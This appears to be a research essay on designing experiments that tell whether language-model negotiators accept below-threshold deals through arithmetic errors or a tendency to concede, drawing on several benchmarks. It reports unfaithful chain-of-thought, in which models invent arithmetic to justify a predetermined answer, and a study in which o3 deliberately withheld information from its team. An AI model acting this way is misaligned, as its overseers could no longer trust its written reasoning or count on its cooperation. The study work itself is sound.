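| GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |

Two other reasoning models almost never accepted such deals. The share was 0.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Every version received the same voting prompt, so its invitation to consider the total was not enough for the models without reasoning. They had to look up five entries, add them and compare the result with a threshold, in two or three sentences that also had to cover several other matters. The scenarios also left little room for error, since only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 deals in each one met the thresholds of all four honest parties.

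Reasoning seems to have helped mainly by giving the models room to work out what offers were worth, which they had been misjudging or not checking. Without reasoning, Grok-4.1-Fast made 133 deals, of which 61 were below a threshold. With reasoning, it made fewer deals, 83, but all of them were acceptable, up from 72. GPT-5.4-Mini's acceptable deals rose from 64 to 163. If reasoning had only made the models more stubborn, they should have lost some good deals along with the bad. It may also have made them less willing to accept a loss that they had recognised.

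The 28 below-threshold deals that GPT-5.4-Mini made with reasoning are harder to interpret. Each honest party had instructions to aim for the highest score it could get, with the no-deal payoff described as a floor. Two of the four honest parties also had instructions to be pragmatic deal-makers, willing to give up some of their own points to secure agreement. That advice was about deals that clear the threshold, but the model could have applied it to deals that don't. If the voters' notes contain the correct total and threshold and compare them correctly, the model knew these deals were worse than no agreement when it accepted them. The study doesn't report checking this. It was about trust, and it focused on the reasoning versions of Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash because they respected their thresholds and still often failed to agree.

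The same game could address this question with a small change: in a random half of the negotiations, the voting prompt would require the model to enter the five entries, the total and the threshold in separate fields. Private notes don't carry over to later rounds in this game, so an earlier calculation could affect a later vote only through what the parties had said and done in public.

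## Comparing the stated score with the true score

Once a scoring prompt has produced a total for each accepted deal, the experimenter can compare that total with the true score and the threshold. This comparison sorts most below-threshold deals by cause, provided the model used the total in its decision.

### Sorting the deals

The supplier's deals can be classified from its notes. A deal counts as a calculation error if the model recalls its threshold correctly but states a score of 55 or more. If the stated score is correct, the deal is a knowing acceptance when the model notes that the score is below 55, and a threshold error when it recalls the wrong threshold or gets the comparison backwards.

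Some deals fit none of these descriptions. A model might score the 49-point offer at 52, correctly recall the threshold of 55 and still accept. The miscalculation doesn't explain the acceptance, since 52 was also too low. A model that states 52 and recalls the threshold as 50 has made two errors, and would have refused if it had avoided either one. Other notes may have no total, or two different totals. The safest approach is to report all of these as unclassifiable and describe them separately.

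Suppose the experimenter presents 200 final offers worth less than 55, and the model accepts 24 of them:

| What the notes contain | Accepted deals | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A stated score of 55 or more, and the correct threshold | 15 | Calculation error |
| The correct score, the correct threshold and the correct comparison | 6 | Knowing acceptance |
| No usable score | 3 | Unclassifiable |

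Calculation errors account for most of these deals. Knowing acceptances account for 6 of the 24, or up to 9 if the three unclassifiable deals are included. Without the unclassifiable deals, the share is 6 of 21, or 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 52%. Both calculation errors and knowing acceptances occur, but the sample is too small to show how common each is.

Unusable notes can be much more common than this. In the multi-issue games of Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's final output broke the required format in about 45% of negotiations, often because the model added explanations to an otherwise correct answer. Dropping such cases could bias the result, because if a model tends to explain itself when it accepts a loss, the discarded notes will contain a disproportionate number of knowing acceptances.

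The share of knowing acceptances among bad deals is also a poor measure of how willing a model is to concede. A better measure is how often the model accepts offers it has correctly scored as too low. If it scored 170 of the 200 offers correctly, it knowingly accepted 6 of 170, or 3.5%. Another model might score all 200 correctly and also accept 6, or 3%. The two are about equally willing to accept a known loss, but knowing acceptances make up a quarter of the first model's bad deals and all of the second's. As models get better at arithmetic, this share will rise even if their willingness to concede stays the same.

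### Counting wrongful rejections

A model that misreads its payoff table at random should refuse some good offers as well as accept some bad ones. To check, the experimenter can present another 200 offers, each worth more than 55 points. These offers have to be final, because refusing 61 points may be good bargaining if a better offer could follow, but it is a mistake if the only alternative is worth 55.

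The model accepted 15 bad deals after scoring them too high. If it also wrongly refuses 14 good deals because it scored them too low, its errors seem to go in both directions. If it wrongly refuses only three, its errors lean towards agreement, because a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of mistake were equally likely.

Equal numbers of wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals should be expected only if the two sets of offers are equally easy to get wrong, which the experimenter can check from the payoff table. Four of the ten ways to misread one entry in the 49-point offer give a total of 55 or more. The offer with the second option on every issue is worth 57, and five of its ten possible misreadings give a total below 55. Random misreading would therefore cause slightly more wrongful refusals than wrongful acceptances for this pair. The imbalance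 would be larger with a threshold of 85, because an offer near that threshold already has the best option on most issues, so most misreadings lower its total.

Errors that lean towards agreement can have causes other than a willingness to concede. The supplier's table lists the best option first, so a model that tends to read the entry one column to the left will overestimate most offers. A model that scores withdrawn terms instead of current ones will overestimate offers from a buyer who has been taking back concessions and underestimate offers from one who has been adding them. The experimenter can rule out both explanations by shuffling the columns and using offers with no history.

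The six knowing acceptances need to be compared separately with final offers that the model correctly scored above 55 but refused. If there are five or six such refusals, the model's answers depend only loosely on its calculations. If there are none, the model does seem to favour agreement, though a six-to-zero split would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

### PieArena's two measures

No published study has reported counts like these for a negotiation. PieArena comes closest, because Zhu and colleagues measured separately whether a model correctly stated the value of its deal and whether the deal was better than no agreement.

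The thirteen models each played every other model in three games: negotiating a job offer with several terms, a license with an upfront payment and a bonus that depended on regulatory approval, and a single price. Each model met each opponent six times in each role, so it took part in 144 negotiations per game. To close a deal, a model sent a fixed marker announcing agreement, followed by the terms. In the job and license games, it also reported its own payoff.

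Computation accuracy is 1 if the reported payoff exactly equals the true one and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues describe BATNA compliance in words as whether a deal gives a party at least as much as its own BATNA, but their formula requires both parties to get at least their BATNA. The published rates probably follow the verbal description. Under the formula, a deal that left one model below its BATNA would also count against its opponent, yet eight models have perfect compliance in the multi-issue games even though each of them negotiated with the five that don't.

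These are the results for the four models with the lowest compliance, and for GPT-5:

| Model | Reported own payoff correctly (multi-issue games) | Met BATNA (multi-issue games) | Met BATNA (all three games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Grok-3 | 15.3% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 44.8% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

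Accuracy covers only the multi-issue games, so it corresponds to the middle column. The percentages and deal rates imply that GPT-4.1 made about 278 multi-issue deals, misreported its payoff in about 263 and fell below its BATNA in about 9. Even if wrong totals caused all nine, more than 250 other wrong totals did not lead to a deal below its BATNA. For ERNIE 4.5, at most 16 of about 127 wrong totals led to such a deal.

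Many of the errors may have been small, since a total that was off by a single point would count as wrong. When business students played the job-offer game against GPT-5, each side gained more than 20,000 points on average over its BATNA. Accuracy had no detectable effect on how well a model bargained. In a regression on 3,270 multi-issue deals, reporting the right payoff when the opponent didn't was associated with only 0.04 percentage points more of the joint gain. That analysis left out any deal in which a party failed to beat its BATNA, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy prevents bad deals.

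The stated payoff also comes after the marker that closes the deal, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers. Its 5.4% shows that it could rarely produce the right total on the spot, but not whether it had a rough idea of the deal's value when it decided to accept.

### Testing for a deal-closing bias

The published tables can't confirm the deal-closing bias that Zhu and colleagues suggest, because the tables average accuracy and compliance separately and don't show which deals had both a wrong total and a payoff below the BATNA. GPT-4.1 reported about 15 payoffs correctly. Its nine below-BATNA deals could all be among those 15, which would suggest a bias towards closing, or they could all be outside that group.

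Matching the two measures deal by deal would help, mainly by showing whether the reported payoff on each bad deal was at or above the BATNA. A wrong total alone would mean little for GPT-4.1. Around 95% of all its deals had one, so eight or nine of its nine below-BATNA deals would too, even if the errors had nothing to do with the acceptances. ERNIE 4.5 offers a better test because it reported nearly half its payoffs correctly. If accuracy were unrelated to bad deals, about 9 of its 16 below-BATNA deals would have a wrong total. If all 16 did, and the totals were high enough to justify accepting, calculation errors would be the likely cause.

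Anyone could do this analysis, because the dataset is public and Zhu and colleagues recorded the signed error for each deal, which is the reported payoff minus the true one. The four weaker models made only about 42 below-BATNA deals in the multi-issue games, few enough to read by hand. Some of these deals could still be ambiguous, because the payoff fields that the study mentions give the value of the deal but not the BATNA. If a model correctly reported a total below its BATNA, it may have knowingly accepted a worse deal or been mistaken about the BATNA.

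A second set of results suggests that bad deals don't depend only on how often a model gets the total wrong. Zhu and colleagues also had the models use private notes to track offers and plan each round. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.0%, but its compliance in the multi-issue games fell from 96.8% to 89.6%, which raised the number of bad deals from about 9 to about 29. ERNIE 4.5's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while its compliance rose from 93.0% to 98.2%.

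If wrong totals alone caused the bad deals, the two should have risen and fallen together. But accuracy doesn't measure the size of an error, so GPT-4.1's errors may have become larger without becoming more frequent. The planning instructions also told models to close when the best available deal met their "acceptance criteria", which might have encouraged GPT-4.1 to settle. However, every model received the same instruction, and ERNIE 4.5 made fewer bad deals with it.

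Zhu and colleagues chose their models in a way that makes a strong deal-closing bias harder to find. They started with 326 models, of which 232 worked reliably through the software. They then had each model negotiate with a copy of itself six times in a case where no deal could suit both sides, and kept only the 149 that walked away every time. Those models then played another job-offer game six times, in which both copies had to beat their BATNA in every run, match each other's terms exactly and respect the game's limits. Only 20 passed. Zhu and colleagues then dropped unstable models and near-duplicates, and added newly released ones, to reach thirteen.

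A model that made a below-BATNA deal in 20% of games would pass six games in a row only 26% of the time, while one that did so in 2% of games would pass 89% of the time. The screening therefore removed many of the models most likely to accept bad deals, whatever their reason, so the compliance rates above are probably higher than those of the models Zhu and colleagues started with.

### Totals that follow the decision

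The supplier's model may already be inclined to agree with a friendly buyer when it writes 57 in its notes, so it could be skewing the total to fit the decision to agree, even though the notes come before the reply. The sorting rule would count this as a calculation error, although the inclination came first.

Language models sometimes make up arithmetic to reach a particular answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a hint that the answer to a problem was 4, then invented arithmetic for a derivation that ended in 4. At one point it reasoned that a value was 0.8, that 4/5 is also 0.8, and that the result was therefore 4.

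*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies answers that a model reaches before it writes any reasoning. The researchers steered models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. In the reasoning they then wrote, the models sometimes used false premises that supported the wrong answer and sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises.

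The same inclination to agree could therefore lead the supplier to accept with a stated score of 57 on one run and a correct score of 49 on another. The rule would classify the first as a calculation error and the second as a knowing acceptance. The experiment used reasoning questions and artificial steering, so it doesn't show how often this happens when models bargain. But some of the 15 apparent calculation errors in the worked example could be rationalisations, so 15 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of real errors. The six correct totals are harder to explain as rationalisations, because a rationalisation would be unlikely to include a figure that counts against the decision.

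*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a fully consistent chain of steps could either have produced the answer or have been added afterwards to explain it. Reading the notes more closely won't show which happened, so the experimenter needs other tests.

One test is to have fresh copies of the model score the same offers without answering them. If the copies' errors go in both directions while the negotiating model's totals are mostly too high, having to decide probably affected the sums. The comparison has to include the offers the model refused. Wrong totals on *accepted* bad deals will mostly be too high even if the model's errors are unbiased, because a model that scores a bad offer too low will refuse it.

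The wrong totals can also help distinguish misread entries from adjusted sums. If the model misreads one entry in the 49-point offer and the result is at least 55, the total must be 57, 59, 64 or 65. If many of the notes contain the correct entries but a total of exactly 55 or 56, the model may be adjusting its sums to reach the threshold.

The most direct test is to edit the notes before the model answers. The same study of unfaithful reasoning gives a definition that fits this test: a model reasons step by step if its answer always follows from the written step, even after someone changes that step. For the supplier, let *A*(*o*, *s*) be the model's answer to offer *o* when its notes give the total *s*. If the model relies on its notes and wants to do at least as well as walking away, then for every offer *o*

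*A*(*o*, *s*) = accept if *s* ≥ 55, and reject if *s* < 55.

The experimenter can take notes with a total of 57, change the warranty entry from 12 to 4 and the total to 49, correct the comparison, and let the model continue. If the model now refuses the deal, the total affected its decision, and if it still accepts, the original error probably wasn't what led it to agree. All three edits are needed because a mismatch might lead the model to return to its earlier figures.

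A simpler test is to check whether the model makes the same decisions with and without notes, but unchanged decisions don't prove that the notes are misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong prior beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Reasoning that misrepresented how the model reached its answer was more common when those beliefs were weak. Notes on offers near the threshold may therefore deserve the most suspicion, since a model is less likely to have a strong view of those offers in advance.

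### Correct totals that the model does not act on

Even a correct total may not have influenced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, distinguishes reasoning written to justify a predetermined answer from reasoning that looks coherent but has no causal connection to the answer. If the supplier's model writes 49, notes that this is below 55 and accepts, its written reasoning may be of the second kind.

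In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two Claude Sonnet agents bargained over a single good that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Each knew its own figure and that some price would benefit both. The buyer accepted a price of 55, which would have meant a loss of 13.6, even though it recommended rejection in the accompanying explanation. A safeguard blocked the trade, and both agents received zero.

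A calculation error is an unlikely cause, because this game required no addition and the explanation supported the right decision. But the researchers chose the transcript as an example of inconsistent behaviour. They report that Sonnet tried to accept other losing offers despite having access to its own value or cost. It would take repeated runs, including some with good offers, to tell whether Sonnet leans towards agreement or sometimes just outputs the wrong action.

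Another transcript in the study shows why the stated score should come from private notes. A seller whose cost was 22.4 told the buyer that offers of 25 and 26 were below its cost. The seller may have compared the numbers wrongly, or it may have exaggerated its cost to get a higher price.

A model's choices can also depart from its working in a consistent direction when there is no counterpart to please. In the repeated-choice experiment from *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, even when Gemma2 27B's working identified the right option, the model chose it only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

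A model could have a similar habit of accepting offers, for instance because most of the negotiations in its training data ended in agreement. Comparing wrongful acceptances with wrongful rejections would detect this habit but wouldn't show that the model was giving way to the other side. The parallel is limited, however, because much of the problem in the study seems to have been a reluctance to explore, and a supplier facing a final offer has nothing to explore. Gemma2 27B came close to the performance of a standard algorithm once the researchers had it try every option at the start. The study also covered only small and medium-sized models, and its researchers call for similar work on frontier systems.

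In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models write a private note before each message, including what they would accept on each issue, and checked whether their offers matched. A model failed on "internal faithfulness" if, for example, it noted that it would accept no fewer than four slices of a shared pizza and then proposed to take three. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, scores ranged from 0.79 for Claude 2 and Google's chat-bison to 0.91 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where 1 means that offers always matched the notes.

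Even the best of those models sometimes went past limits it had just written down. It wasn't knowingly accepting a loss in these cases, though. Davidson and colleagues scored a failed negotiation as zero, so a model had little to lose by agreeing. The notes also gave a separate limit for each issue, so in a game with two issues, a model could sensibly go past its limit on one in return for a gain on the other. A single total for the whole deal, as in the supplier's notes, avoids that problem.

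More recent work suggests that writing down a sensible plan doesn't guarantee a better result. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before they made an offer. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient, so someone who read only the notes would have overestimated how well the agents were bargaining.

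### Decisions made without written reasoning

Models can also reach answers through calculations that they don't write down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases where a model made an error in an intermediate step but still gave the right final answer. Following the written steps would have given a different result, so the model must have corrected the error or found the answer another way without writing that down.

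For example, the supplier's notes could list entries of 20, 15, 12, 7 and 3, which add up to 57, but give a total of 49. The model may have misread the warranty and then made an addition error that happened to cancel the mistake, or it may have reached 49 without using the entries. If it accepts the deal, the total is evidence that it did so knowingly, while the entries are evidence of a calculation error. Code can find such notes by adding up the entries, and the experimenter should count them as unclassifiable unless editing the notes shows which figure the model relied on.

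If a model writes nothing before it accepts, there is even less evidence of why it accepted. A correct total given afterwards shows only that the model was able to recognise the loss. If the total is wrong, the model may have accepted because of the same mistake, or without considering the points at all. In that case the experimenter has to rely on the pattern of offers that the model accepts and refuses.

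## Experiments that remove the arithmetic or change the pressure to agree

When a model writes nothing before it accepts, or writes a total it may not have used, an experimenter can still look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and watching whether the bad deals go away. If the supplier's model accepts 49 points because it adds wrongly, giving it the correct total should stop it. If it accepts because it wants an agreement, it already has what it needs to refuse, and the total should make little difference. Other changes also separate the two causes:

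| Change | If calculation errors cause the bad deals | If willingness to concede causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Show the correct score | They mostly stop | They continue |
| Make the sum harder | They become more common | No change |
| Make the buyer friendlier | Little change | They become more common |
| Bring the deadline closer | Little change | They become more common |

The changes in the last two rows may affect the model's calculations as well as the pressure to agree. A friendly buyer may write longer messages, in which a model can more easily mistake a withdrawn term for a current one. A model that is short of time may calculate less carefully. It is therefore best to vary the pressure while displaying the correct score, so that extra calculation errors can't explain a rise in bad deals.

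A test with harder arithmetic must keep the deal's value the same. For example, the supplier's entries of 20, 15, 4, 7 and 3 could become 19.7, 15.4, 4.2, 6.8 and 2.9. These still add up to 49, so accepting still leaves the supplier 6 points worse off than no agreement, but the extra digits give the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose an experimenter presents the supplier's model with final offers worth less than 55 points. The main prompt always states the payoff table and the no-deal payoff. Just before the model answers, it may also see one or both of these lines:

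> By your payoff table, this offer is worth 49 points.
>
> If there is no deal, you receive 55 points.

That makes four versions. With 500 decisions for each, the model accepts this often:

| | No reminder of the threshold | Reminder of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Score not shown** | 12% (60 deals) | 9% (45 deals) |
| **Score shown** | 4% (20 deals) | 3% (15 deals) |

Showing the score lowers acceptance by 8 percentage points without the reminder and by 6 with it, an average of 7 (95% confidence interval about 5 to 9). The reminder lowers acceptance by 3 points without the score and by 1 with it, an average of 2. The interval for that average runs from just below zero to about 4, so the reminder may have had no effect. Most of this model's bad deals seem to come from not having the right total.

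The reminder-only version helps separate arithmetic errors from forgetting the threshold. Acceptance falls from 12% with no help to 3% with both lines, but a model that added perfectly and kept forgetting its threshold could produce the same two figures. For that model, the reminder alone would lower acceptance to about 3%. Here it lowers acceptance only to 9%, so forgetting the threshold can explain only a small part of the problem.

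Like a scoring prompt, the score line could also work by drawing attention to points. An experimenter can test this by adding a version with a true but unhelpful line, such as "The most you can earn from any deal is 100 points." If this version also lowered acceptance to 4%, the model probably hadn't needed help with the sum. The lines should appear on good offers as well as bad ones, because otherwise their presence would reveal which offers are bad.

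The intervals above assume 500 independent decisions. If the experimenter uses 50 offers and runs each ten times, the ten answers to one offer will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, 500 decisions carry as much information as about 179 independent ones (500/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). The interval for the effect of the score would widen to roughly 3 to 11 points. Using the same 50 offers in all four versions recovers some of the lost precision.

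### The 3% that remains

The last 15 acceptances are an upper limit on the number of knowing acceptances in this version. Although the model had seen both figures, and 49 is easy to compare with 55, it may have used its own wrong total instead of the correct score, or compared the figures wrongly. A scoring prompt would expose some of these cases.

Some of those could still be slips, so the experimenter should also show the model both lines for equally clear good offers, worth 61 points, and count how often it refuses them.

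In TERMS-Bench, a single-price bargaining game, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini progressively more about the other side, ending with the exact limit on the price it would accept. With that figure, GPT-5 captured 97% of the available gain, up from about 56% when it had to guess. GPT-4o-mini captured 18%, no better than before, although its reported estimates of the other side were almost perfect. In the main experiment, it lost most of its value by walking away from good deals, not by being generous. When a model still does badly with correct information, the problem may therefore be that it fails to use it.

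The model could also concede more than 3% of the time in an ordinary negotiation, because spelling out the loss may prevent concessions it would have made with only a rough estimate. The 12% without help could include such concessions, which this design would count as calculation errors.

### Taking away the other side

Another approach keeps the arithmetic but removes the pressure to agree, most simply by giving the model a quiz. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier models on questions about existing negotiations between people, including factual questions about points. GPT-4 did best on many of the tasks. A quiz can show that a model can score a deal, but not whether it would turn down a bad one.

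A better test removes the buyer. The supplier's model is given the same payoff table and the same five terms, but as a package that it can take or exchange for 55 points. Nobody proposed the package, so refusing it disappoints no one. If the model takes 49-point packages as often as it accepts 49-point offers from a buyer, a tendency to please the buyer is unlikely to be the cause.

Economists faced the same problem with people. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund. A dollar in the fund might return 50 cents to every member, so a group of five does best if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping the dollar. People usually contribute a good deal anyway, perhaps out of kindness or perhaps because they don't understand that contributing costs them money.

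Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, compared versions of a public-goods game that paid people differently. One version paid them according to how their earnings ranked against the others'. Contributing raised the others' earnings and lowered the contributor's rank, and the total prize money was fixed, so the group could gain nothing by cooperating. Andreoni therefore used contributions in this version to measure confusion. In another version, people saw their ranks but received the usual payments, and he measured kindness by how much more they contributed than in the version that paid by rank. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood the incentives and chose to be kind.

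In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban replaced the other group members with computers. Participants knew this, and knew their choices could not affect what the computers contributed. Contributing helped nobody, so Houser and Kurzban attributed whatever people still contributed to confusion. These contributions were about half of what people contributed when they played with other people.

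The same subtraction can be applied to the supplier. If the model accepts 12% of bad offers from a buyer and 7% of identical packages with no buyer, about 5 percentage points depend on there being a buyer. The 50% estimates don't apply here because they describe people in a different game. The method also assumes that confusion is the same in both versions, which is doubtful for a language model because removing the buyer also removes the conversation, where the model could misread a withdrawn term. One solution is to keep a log of changing terms and attribute it to an automatic price feed. Models may also treat a described machine much as they treat a described person, in which case the "no buyer" version wouldn't remove the tendency to please.

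### Bargaining over one price

When a negotiation covers only price, the model has no payoff table to misread and nothing to add. A buyer whose limit is 55 only has to notice that 60 is more than 55. If models rarely breach their limits in this game but often do so when negotiating five issues, arithmetic errors become a more likely explanation than willingness to concede.

TERMS-Bench is the largest test of this kind. Each of its thirteen models played 1,800 episodes, including 600 in which no price could suit both sides and any agreement meant a loss for the model. Across all thirteen models, those episodes totaled 7,800, and only one ended in an agreement, made by Qwen3.6-Plus.

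The models did sometimes go past their limits without closing a deal. Zhang and colleagues report a breach in 2.06% of Qwen3.6-Plus's episodes, 1.50% of Grok 4.20's, 1.33% of GLM-5.1's and 0.61% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Seven models had none. All 99 breaches by those four models came in episodes where no deal was possible. Qwen3.6-Plus had a breach in 37 of its 600 such episodes, or about 6%. Apart from its one agreement, these must have been mostly offers that the counterpart did not take, because accepting the counterpart's price would have closed the deal.

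Calculation errors like the supplier's can't explain those offers. The models may have compared two prices wrongly, or tried to save a failing negotiation. They never breached their limits when a deal was possible, which fits the second explanation. But it also fits a simpler one, that models bargain closer to their limits when no deal is possible, so a mistake is more likely to take an offer past the limit.

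In the six-party construction game, which involves multiple issues, two teams found that between 2.69% and 11.15% of GPT-4o-mini's proposals fell below its own minimum. In TERMS-Bench, it went past its limit in none of 1,800 episodes. The games obviously differ in arithmetic, but they also differ in the pressure to agree. The six-party prompts urge parties to be flexible and find a compromise. The TERMS-Bench prompt describes a "rational negotiating agent", forbids accepting a loss, and reveals that the counterpart is simulated. Because of the simulated counterpart, it also resembles the version in which Houser and Kurzban's participants played with computers. GPT-4o-mini also refused so readily in TERMS-Bench that it closed only 52% of the deals it could have made.

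A cleaner comparison would remove the arithmetic from the six-party game but keep its encouragement to compromise, or add arithmetic to TERMS-Bench. A commercial version of TERMS-Bench may include such arithmetic, because a merchant's price limit is the resale value of a unit minus the cost of fulfilling the order and a minimum margin. Across 192 scenarios, 32.6% of GPT-4o-mini's deals lost money, while none of Claude Opus 4.6's did. Subtraction errors could explain GPT-4o-mini's losses only if it had to calculate the limit itself because the prompt didn't state it.

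The figure is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as deals with a negative profit and in another as deals beyond the price limit, and these can differ. The profit formula subtracts a fixed overhead that the formula for the limit leaves out, so a small order just inside the limit can lose money. This overhead may explain why two simple programs that only ever concede towards their limits lost money on 2.1% of their deals. It suggests that a few of GPT-4o-mini's losses were not breaches of the limit either.

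The main experiment also tests whether the counterpart's manner matters. It includes two pairs of simulated counterparts. Both members of a pair set prices by the same rules, but only one expresses its attitude, which isn't always friendly, in its messages. The five models with any breaches in the published breakdown went past their limits in 39 of 1,000 no-deal episodes against expressive counterparts and 29 of 1,000 against guarded ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rate was about the same against a hostile counterpart that applied pressure, at 18 in 500. When a deal was possible, expressive messages reduced the models' gains, so a counterpart's tone may affect how much a model gives away even when it has little effect on whether the model breaches its limit.

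### A clock on a fixed payoff table

A deadline can add pressure without changing the payoffs. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job package with seven issues, including salary, starting date and location. The employer could earn up to 16,325 points and the candidate up to 19,200. Each had an alternative worth 4,500 points. The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken aloud at 150 words per minute.

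In the control condition, the models were told the time limit once, at the start, while in the other main condition they were also shown before each turn how many seconds remained. Across 300 negotiations in each condition, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal 4% of the time without the countdown and 32% with it. The arithmetic was equally hard in both conditions, the offers were worth about the same, and the model wrote about as much reasoning per message, so the countdown seems to have changed which offers the model would accept, or when.

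Sehgal and colleagues estimated the effect on single offers with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of acceptance to several factors at once. With the time limit and the recipient's payoff held constant, showing the clock multiplied the odds by 6.38. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient multiplied them by 2.01. Showing the clock therefore had about the same effect as offering the recipient 2,650 more points (ln 6.38 / ln 2.01 ≈ 2.65).

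That is a large effect of pressure on acceptance, but not evidence of below-threshold deals. The study reports no count of accepted deals worth less than 4,500, and its regression suggests there were few. For an offer worth exactly 4,500 to the recipient, with 360 seconds in total and the clock visible, the published coefficients give log-odds of

−12.43 + 1.60 + 1.85 + 0.70 × 4.5 = −5.83,

or a probability of about 0.3%. For an offer worth 10,000, the same calculation gives about 12%. The estimate for 4,500 is an extrapolation, because models rarely made such poor offers, but it gives no sign that the clock pushed GPT-5.1-chat-latest below its threshold.

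The payoff tables already make deals worse than no agreement unlikely. Every complete contract is worth at least 11,725 points to the two sides together, so they can't both get less than the 4,500 each would have without a deal, and one side can only if the terms are very lopsided. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's final offers were worth about 19,450 to the two sides together on average, more than twice their combined alternatives, so accepting one before time ran out was usually sensible. Raising the alternatives to 9,000 each would be a much harder test of whether models reject deals worse than no agreement.

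With its reasoning switched off and the clock visible, Qwen3-8B made final offers with an average joint value of 6,457. No complete contract can be worth that little, so some offers must have left terms blank or used options that were not in the tables. Anyone counting below-threshold deals in these data therefore needs to check first that the contracts are complete.

Shorter time limits did not raise acceptance either. The odds of acceptance were 4.97 times as high with a 360-second limit as with a 240-second limit. A longer negotiation gives the two sides more turns to reach terms both can accept, which may outweigh any loss of urgency. To isolate the effect of time pressure, an experimenter could present the same final offer, worth 4,300 points, with either 20 or 200 seconds left.

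The wording of the pressure mattered as much as the information. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a line before each turn urging the models to hurry, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals than it had with the countdown, though the line gave no time. Repeating the original limit before each turn raised its deal rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%. Part of any deadline effect may therefore come from models obeying a phrase that sounds like an instruction to settle. The countdown's effect also varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 44.7% to 72.0% but left Qwen3-8B's, without reasoning, at about 31%.

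### Inability and unwillingness in teams

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied the opposite failure, in which models help their partners too little. They had software do one part of the job perfectly and looked at what still went wrong, a method similar to showing the supplier its score.

Ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task needs four pieces of information, which other copies usually hold. A copy can ask for pieces, send pieces that others have asked for, and submit finished tasks. Sending costs nothing and earns the sender nothing, but the instructions are to maximise the revenue of the whole group. When software makes all the requests, any shortfall should come from copies that don't send. When software answers all the requests, it should come from copies that don't ask or submit properly. The figures are percentages, rounded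 to whole numbers, of what a simple, fully cooperative program achieved:

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the work but deliberately withheld information, whereas Gemini-2.5-Flash shared when asked but was poor at asking and submitting. Two further results support this for o3. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private notes, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. Its output also nearly tripled when senders earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, although a bonus doesn't make a model any more able to send.

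The o3-mini result is harder to explain. Its output fell by two-thirds when requests were automated, though automation should have helped or made no difference. Without automation, it had answered 94.6% of the requests it received, so it didn't seem unwilling to share. The flood of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, or it may have shared more readily when it was also making its own requests. Either way, the automation changed the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Displaying a score could also change how a negotiator behaves, which is another reason to include the version with an unhelpful line about points.

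The remedies also don't clearly separate unwilling models from incompetent ones. GPT-5-mini looked unwilling in the table, but plain instructions on what to request, send and submit raised its output by 99%, more than the bonus did. Those instructions included sending what others ask for, so they may have improved its willingness as well as its competence.

The bonus suggests a useful addition to the supplier experiment, varying the size of the loss while showing the score. A model that is willing to give up some points for an agreement should accept 53 points more often than 49, and 49 more often than 30. If a model accepts all three equally often, its acceptances look more like mistakes.

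### When to call it a disposition

The 3% in the four-version experiment came from one prompt, one buyer and one supply contract. Before calling it dispositional concession, an experimenter would need to reproduce it with different prompts, buyers and contracts, while still showing the score and the threshold.

Some prompts should give no encouragement to agree, and others should forbid bad deals. The model being tested should face friendly, neutral and hostile buyers, preferably played by different models, and should also judge packages with no buyer. If it accepts a bad package just as often without a buyer, the problem is something other than willingness to concede. The scenarios should vary the goods, the model's role and the threshold, so that a habit such as treating 50 points as a pass mark isn't mistaken for willingness to concede.

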